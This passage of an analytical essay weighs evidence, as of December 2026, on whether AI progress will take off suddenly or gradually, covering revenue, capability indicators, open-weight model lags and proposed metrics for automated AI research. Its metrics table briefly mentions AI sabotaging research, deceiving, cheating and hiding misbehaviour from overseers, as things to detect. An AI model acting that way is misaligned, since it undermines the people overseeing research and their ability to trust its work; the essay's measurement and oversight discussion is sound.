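| $100 billion | 33% | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 17% | 6 |

Christiano expected AI revenue to be around $1 billion in 2023. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $105 billion, which gives a factor of almost exactly 3 in favour of the gradual view. Someone who started at even odds should now give that view a probability of 75%. Counting other companies would matter little, since doubling the revenue would raise the factor only to 3.6. The choice of range matters more. The factor falls to 2.3 if the upper limit is $100 trillion and rises to about 5 if it is $1 trillion.

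One critic replied that people who expect a sudden takeoff never made this prediction. Their view concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and it is compatible with any forecast of what language models will earn. Likewise, the law of conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive substance decays, so measuring the decay doesn't count against the law. The critic added that $1 billion was never in doubt, because translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry and computers had been able to do some of it for decades.

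Christiano answered that a belief about takeoff speed does imply a limit on what earlier AI can do. If language models transform the economy before the new kind of AI arrives, takeoff has been gradual. Anyone who expects a sudden takeoff therefore has to think either that revenue from earlier AI will stop growing before that AI transforms the economy, or that the new kind will arrive first.

The critic is right that the factor of 3 depends on a distribution that Christiano chose. The evidence so far doesn't count against someone who always expected revenue from language models to level off at a few trillion dollars a year. But that person should lose confidence as revenue approaches that level, which could happen soon. If the two companies' revenue tripled every year, it would pass $1 trillion about two years after August 2026.

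Until a sudden takeoff happens, this kind of evidence can only count against one, as Christiano accepts. It also applies mainly to the idea that powerful AI will come from almost nowhere, since a company that already earns $50 billion a year could still make a discovery that puts its next model decades ahead.

### Seven indicators in December 2026

Other indicators follow capability more directly. The table lists what people who hold each view should expect to see. Its figure for open models, also called open-weight models, comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

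| Indicator | Discontinuity | Fast continuous progress | Slowdown or bust | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from one leading model to the next | One jump worth ten years or more | Frequent gains worth months | Shrinking gains | Latest record worth about four months |
| Doubling time of time horizons | Little change before the jump | Short, perhaps shrinking | Lengthening | About 3.6 months, down from seven |
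| Research speed-up not due to staff or computing power | Could be small until the jump | Rising steadily | Small, or no longer rising | Perhaps 1.7 at Anthropic; none found at Google in October |
| Lead of the best company | Suddenly years | Weeks or months | Shrinking | About a week on one index |
| Lag of open-weight models | Suddenly much longer | Months | Shrinking | About three months |
| Gap between unreleased and public models | Suddenly very large | Months, perhaps growing | Small | Mostly secret |
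| Economic effects | Modest until the jump | Revenue heading for trillions | Revenue levels off | Over $100 billion a year, with slower growth in autumn |

Most of the December figures fit fast continuous progress best. They count against a slowdown more than against a discontinuity, because someone who expects a jump can also expect ordinary progress until it happens. About four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and December 2026 without a jump equal to ten years of progress. Someone who gave such a jump a 10% chance each year would have expected four years without one with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so its absence favours people who expected no jump by a factor of only 1.5. Someone who gave a 30% chance each year that progress would level off would have put the probability of four years without that happening at 24%, so the same period favours people who expected no slowdown by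 a factor of about 4.

The figures are less useful for telling steady exponential growth from the early part of an intelligence explosion. One hypothetical curve doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured for time horizons. On another, the first doubling also takes 3.6 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the last, so the curve grows without limit as it approaches 36 months.

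| Months from the start | How far the accelerating curve is ahead |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 3 times |
| 24 | 14 times |
| 36 | no limit |

The measured horizon of a single model can easily be wrong by a factor of nearly two, so after a year nobody could tell the curves apart with any confidence. The difference would become clear at about 18 months, halfway to the vertical line. Real progress would hit some limit before reaching that line, but the example shows how much of the available time could pass before anyone could tell which curve progress was following.

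### Rivals and open models

If one company made a sudden leap, it should pull away from everyone else. The leading company's margin over its rivals and the lag of open-weight models behind the best ones are therefore better tests for such a leap than the latest record score, and outsiders can measure both.

Leads among AI companies were small and changed hands quickly in autumn 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on 23 October on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The leading models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, and Moonshot released the model's weights within two weeks.

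Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Three earlier open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, with no clear trend, so there is no sign that the leading companies have suddenly pulled away.

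The method probably makes lags look too short. Leading scores rise in steps, and the method dates a score between two steps to the later one, even if the score is well below it. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index. At the recent pace of 14 to 19 points a year, closing an 8-point gap would take five to seven months.

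The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably the better guide. The analysis is older than the other two and found that the gap had grown since January 2025.

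All these comparisons cover only public models. Toner and colleagues point out that if AI made a company's research much faster, the company might keep its best model to itself for longer. The gap between the models companies use internally and those they sell would then grow while the public rankings stayed close. Toner and colleagues consider this gap one of the easier indicators to collect, since a company would only have to disclose what it already knows.

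Effects on the wider economy could also lag behind an explosion in AI research. Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI that can do AI research would quickly learn other work. It could if it needed few examples to learn a new task and could practise in simulation. Needing a lot of data from each industry, or having to wait for one real experiment before designing the next, would delay it. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how much data new models need to learn an unfamiliar task, which would give some warning of how long the delay might be.

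### Fourteen measures of automated research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how much research AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can still oversee the work.

| Metric | What it measures | Needs company data? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | How well AI can reproduce papers, run experiments or choose ideas | No |
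| Team comparisons | Whether people with AI do better than AI alone | No |
| Sabotage drills | Share of deliberate sabotage by a test AI that the company's checks catch | Yes |
| Misalignment tests | How readily models cheat, deceive or sabotage | No |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Partly |
| Staff surveys | How much researchers think AI speeds up each kind of task | Yes |
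| Major decisions | AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Yes |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on research, on directing AI and on checking its work | Yes |
| Defects | Share of AI-made code and analyses with faults, and how long people take to find them | Yes |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | Yes |
| Researchers | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Partly |
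| Use of computing power | Split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Partly |
| Computing's share of spending | Cost of computing as a percentage of research spending | Yes |
| Permissions | What AI may do without human approval | Yes |

Outsiders can test public models, and they can estimate a company's staff numbers from sites such as LinkedIn and its computing use from published spending. The other metrics depend on the company's records or the cooperation of its staff. Outsiders can test unreleased models only if they are given access.

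Several of the metrics are ambiguous on their own. Suppose computing makes up two thirds of a company's research costs and staff the other third. If the company doubles its computing and hires nobody, computing's share rises to 80%. The company may be using AI agents to do researchers' work, or it may have paid for a bigger training run. Data on how it used the computing would help distinguish the two. A large shift towards running agents internally, especially compared with use by customers, would be better evidence of automation.

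Each time AI takes over some tasks, researchers may discover that further progress needs new kinds of work that only people can do. Toner and colleagues call this possibility the expanding pie, and records of how researchers spend their time could test it. If researchers keep moving into such work, people will probably remain a bottleneck. If they spend more and more of their time just approving what AI has done, full automation is probably closer.

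Staff numbers are a poor early warning of a sudden takeoff. As AI improves, researchers become more valuable while they are the only ones who can do the remaining tasks, so a company could keep hiring them until shortly before AI could do all their work.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened, and that its effect on the speed of progress may be very uneven. If automated work takes no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 31% takes researchers from 1.35 to 1.45 times their original speed, while raising it from 94% to 99% takes them from 17 to 100 times. Both increases are five percentage points, so AI's share could rise steadily while research sped up sharply.

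Companies might also exaggerate automation to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps publishing industry-wide totals, and that independent organisations check the figures. Toner and colleagues add that strict reporting laws could backfire if companies' lawyers then stopped staff from sharing information informally.

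### Misleading evidence

A saturated benchmark can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If three successive models score 96%, 98% and 99%, the gains shrink from two points to one, but each model makes half as many mistakes as the last. Replacing an old test with a much harder one can create the opposite illusion, because the first model that can do the new tasks seems to have improved suddenly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, avoids comparing old tests with new ones by setting the best result of each period to 100. This method can measure how far open models are behind, but it can't show whether the leading models are improving faster than before.

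Higher spending can speed up progress temporarily. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year. A company that increased its budget 16-fold in one year would fit two years of normal growth into one, and its models might improve about twice as fast that year. It could not keep doing this for long. When its budget went back to growing fourfold a year, progress would slow down, even though the underlying research had not changed. Someone who saw only the model scores might mistake the temporary acceleration for the start of a takeoff.

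METR is confident that this did not cause the faster progress at Anthropic, but outsiders have to trust its judgement because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence, though METR could say when a removal mattered to its conclusions. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are quite unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would let more people check the estimate, but they might still disagree about it.

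Repeating the assessment would help more. If Anthropic's acceleration came from a single improvement, such as a better family of models or a wave of hiring, its pace should settle at the new level or fall back. If AI's contribution to research is compounding, the pace should keep rising even when staff and computing power grow no faster than before. The two explanations imply very different probabilities of reaching three or four times the old pace by late 2027.
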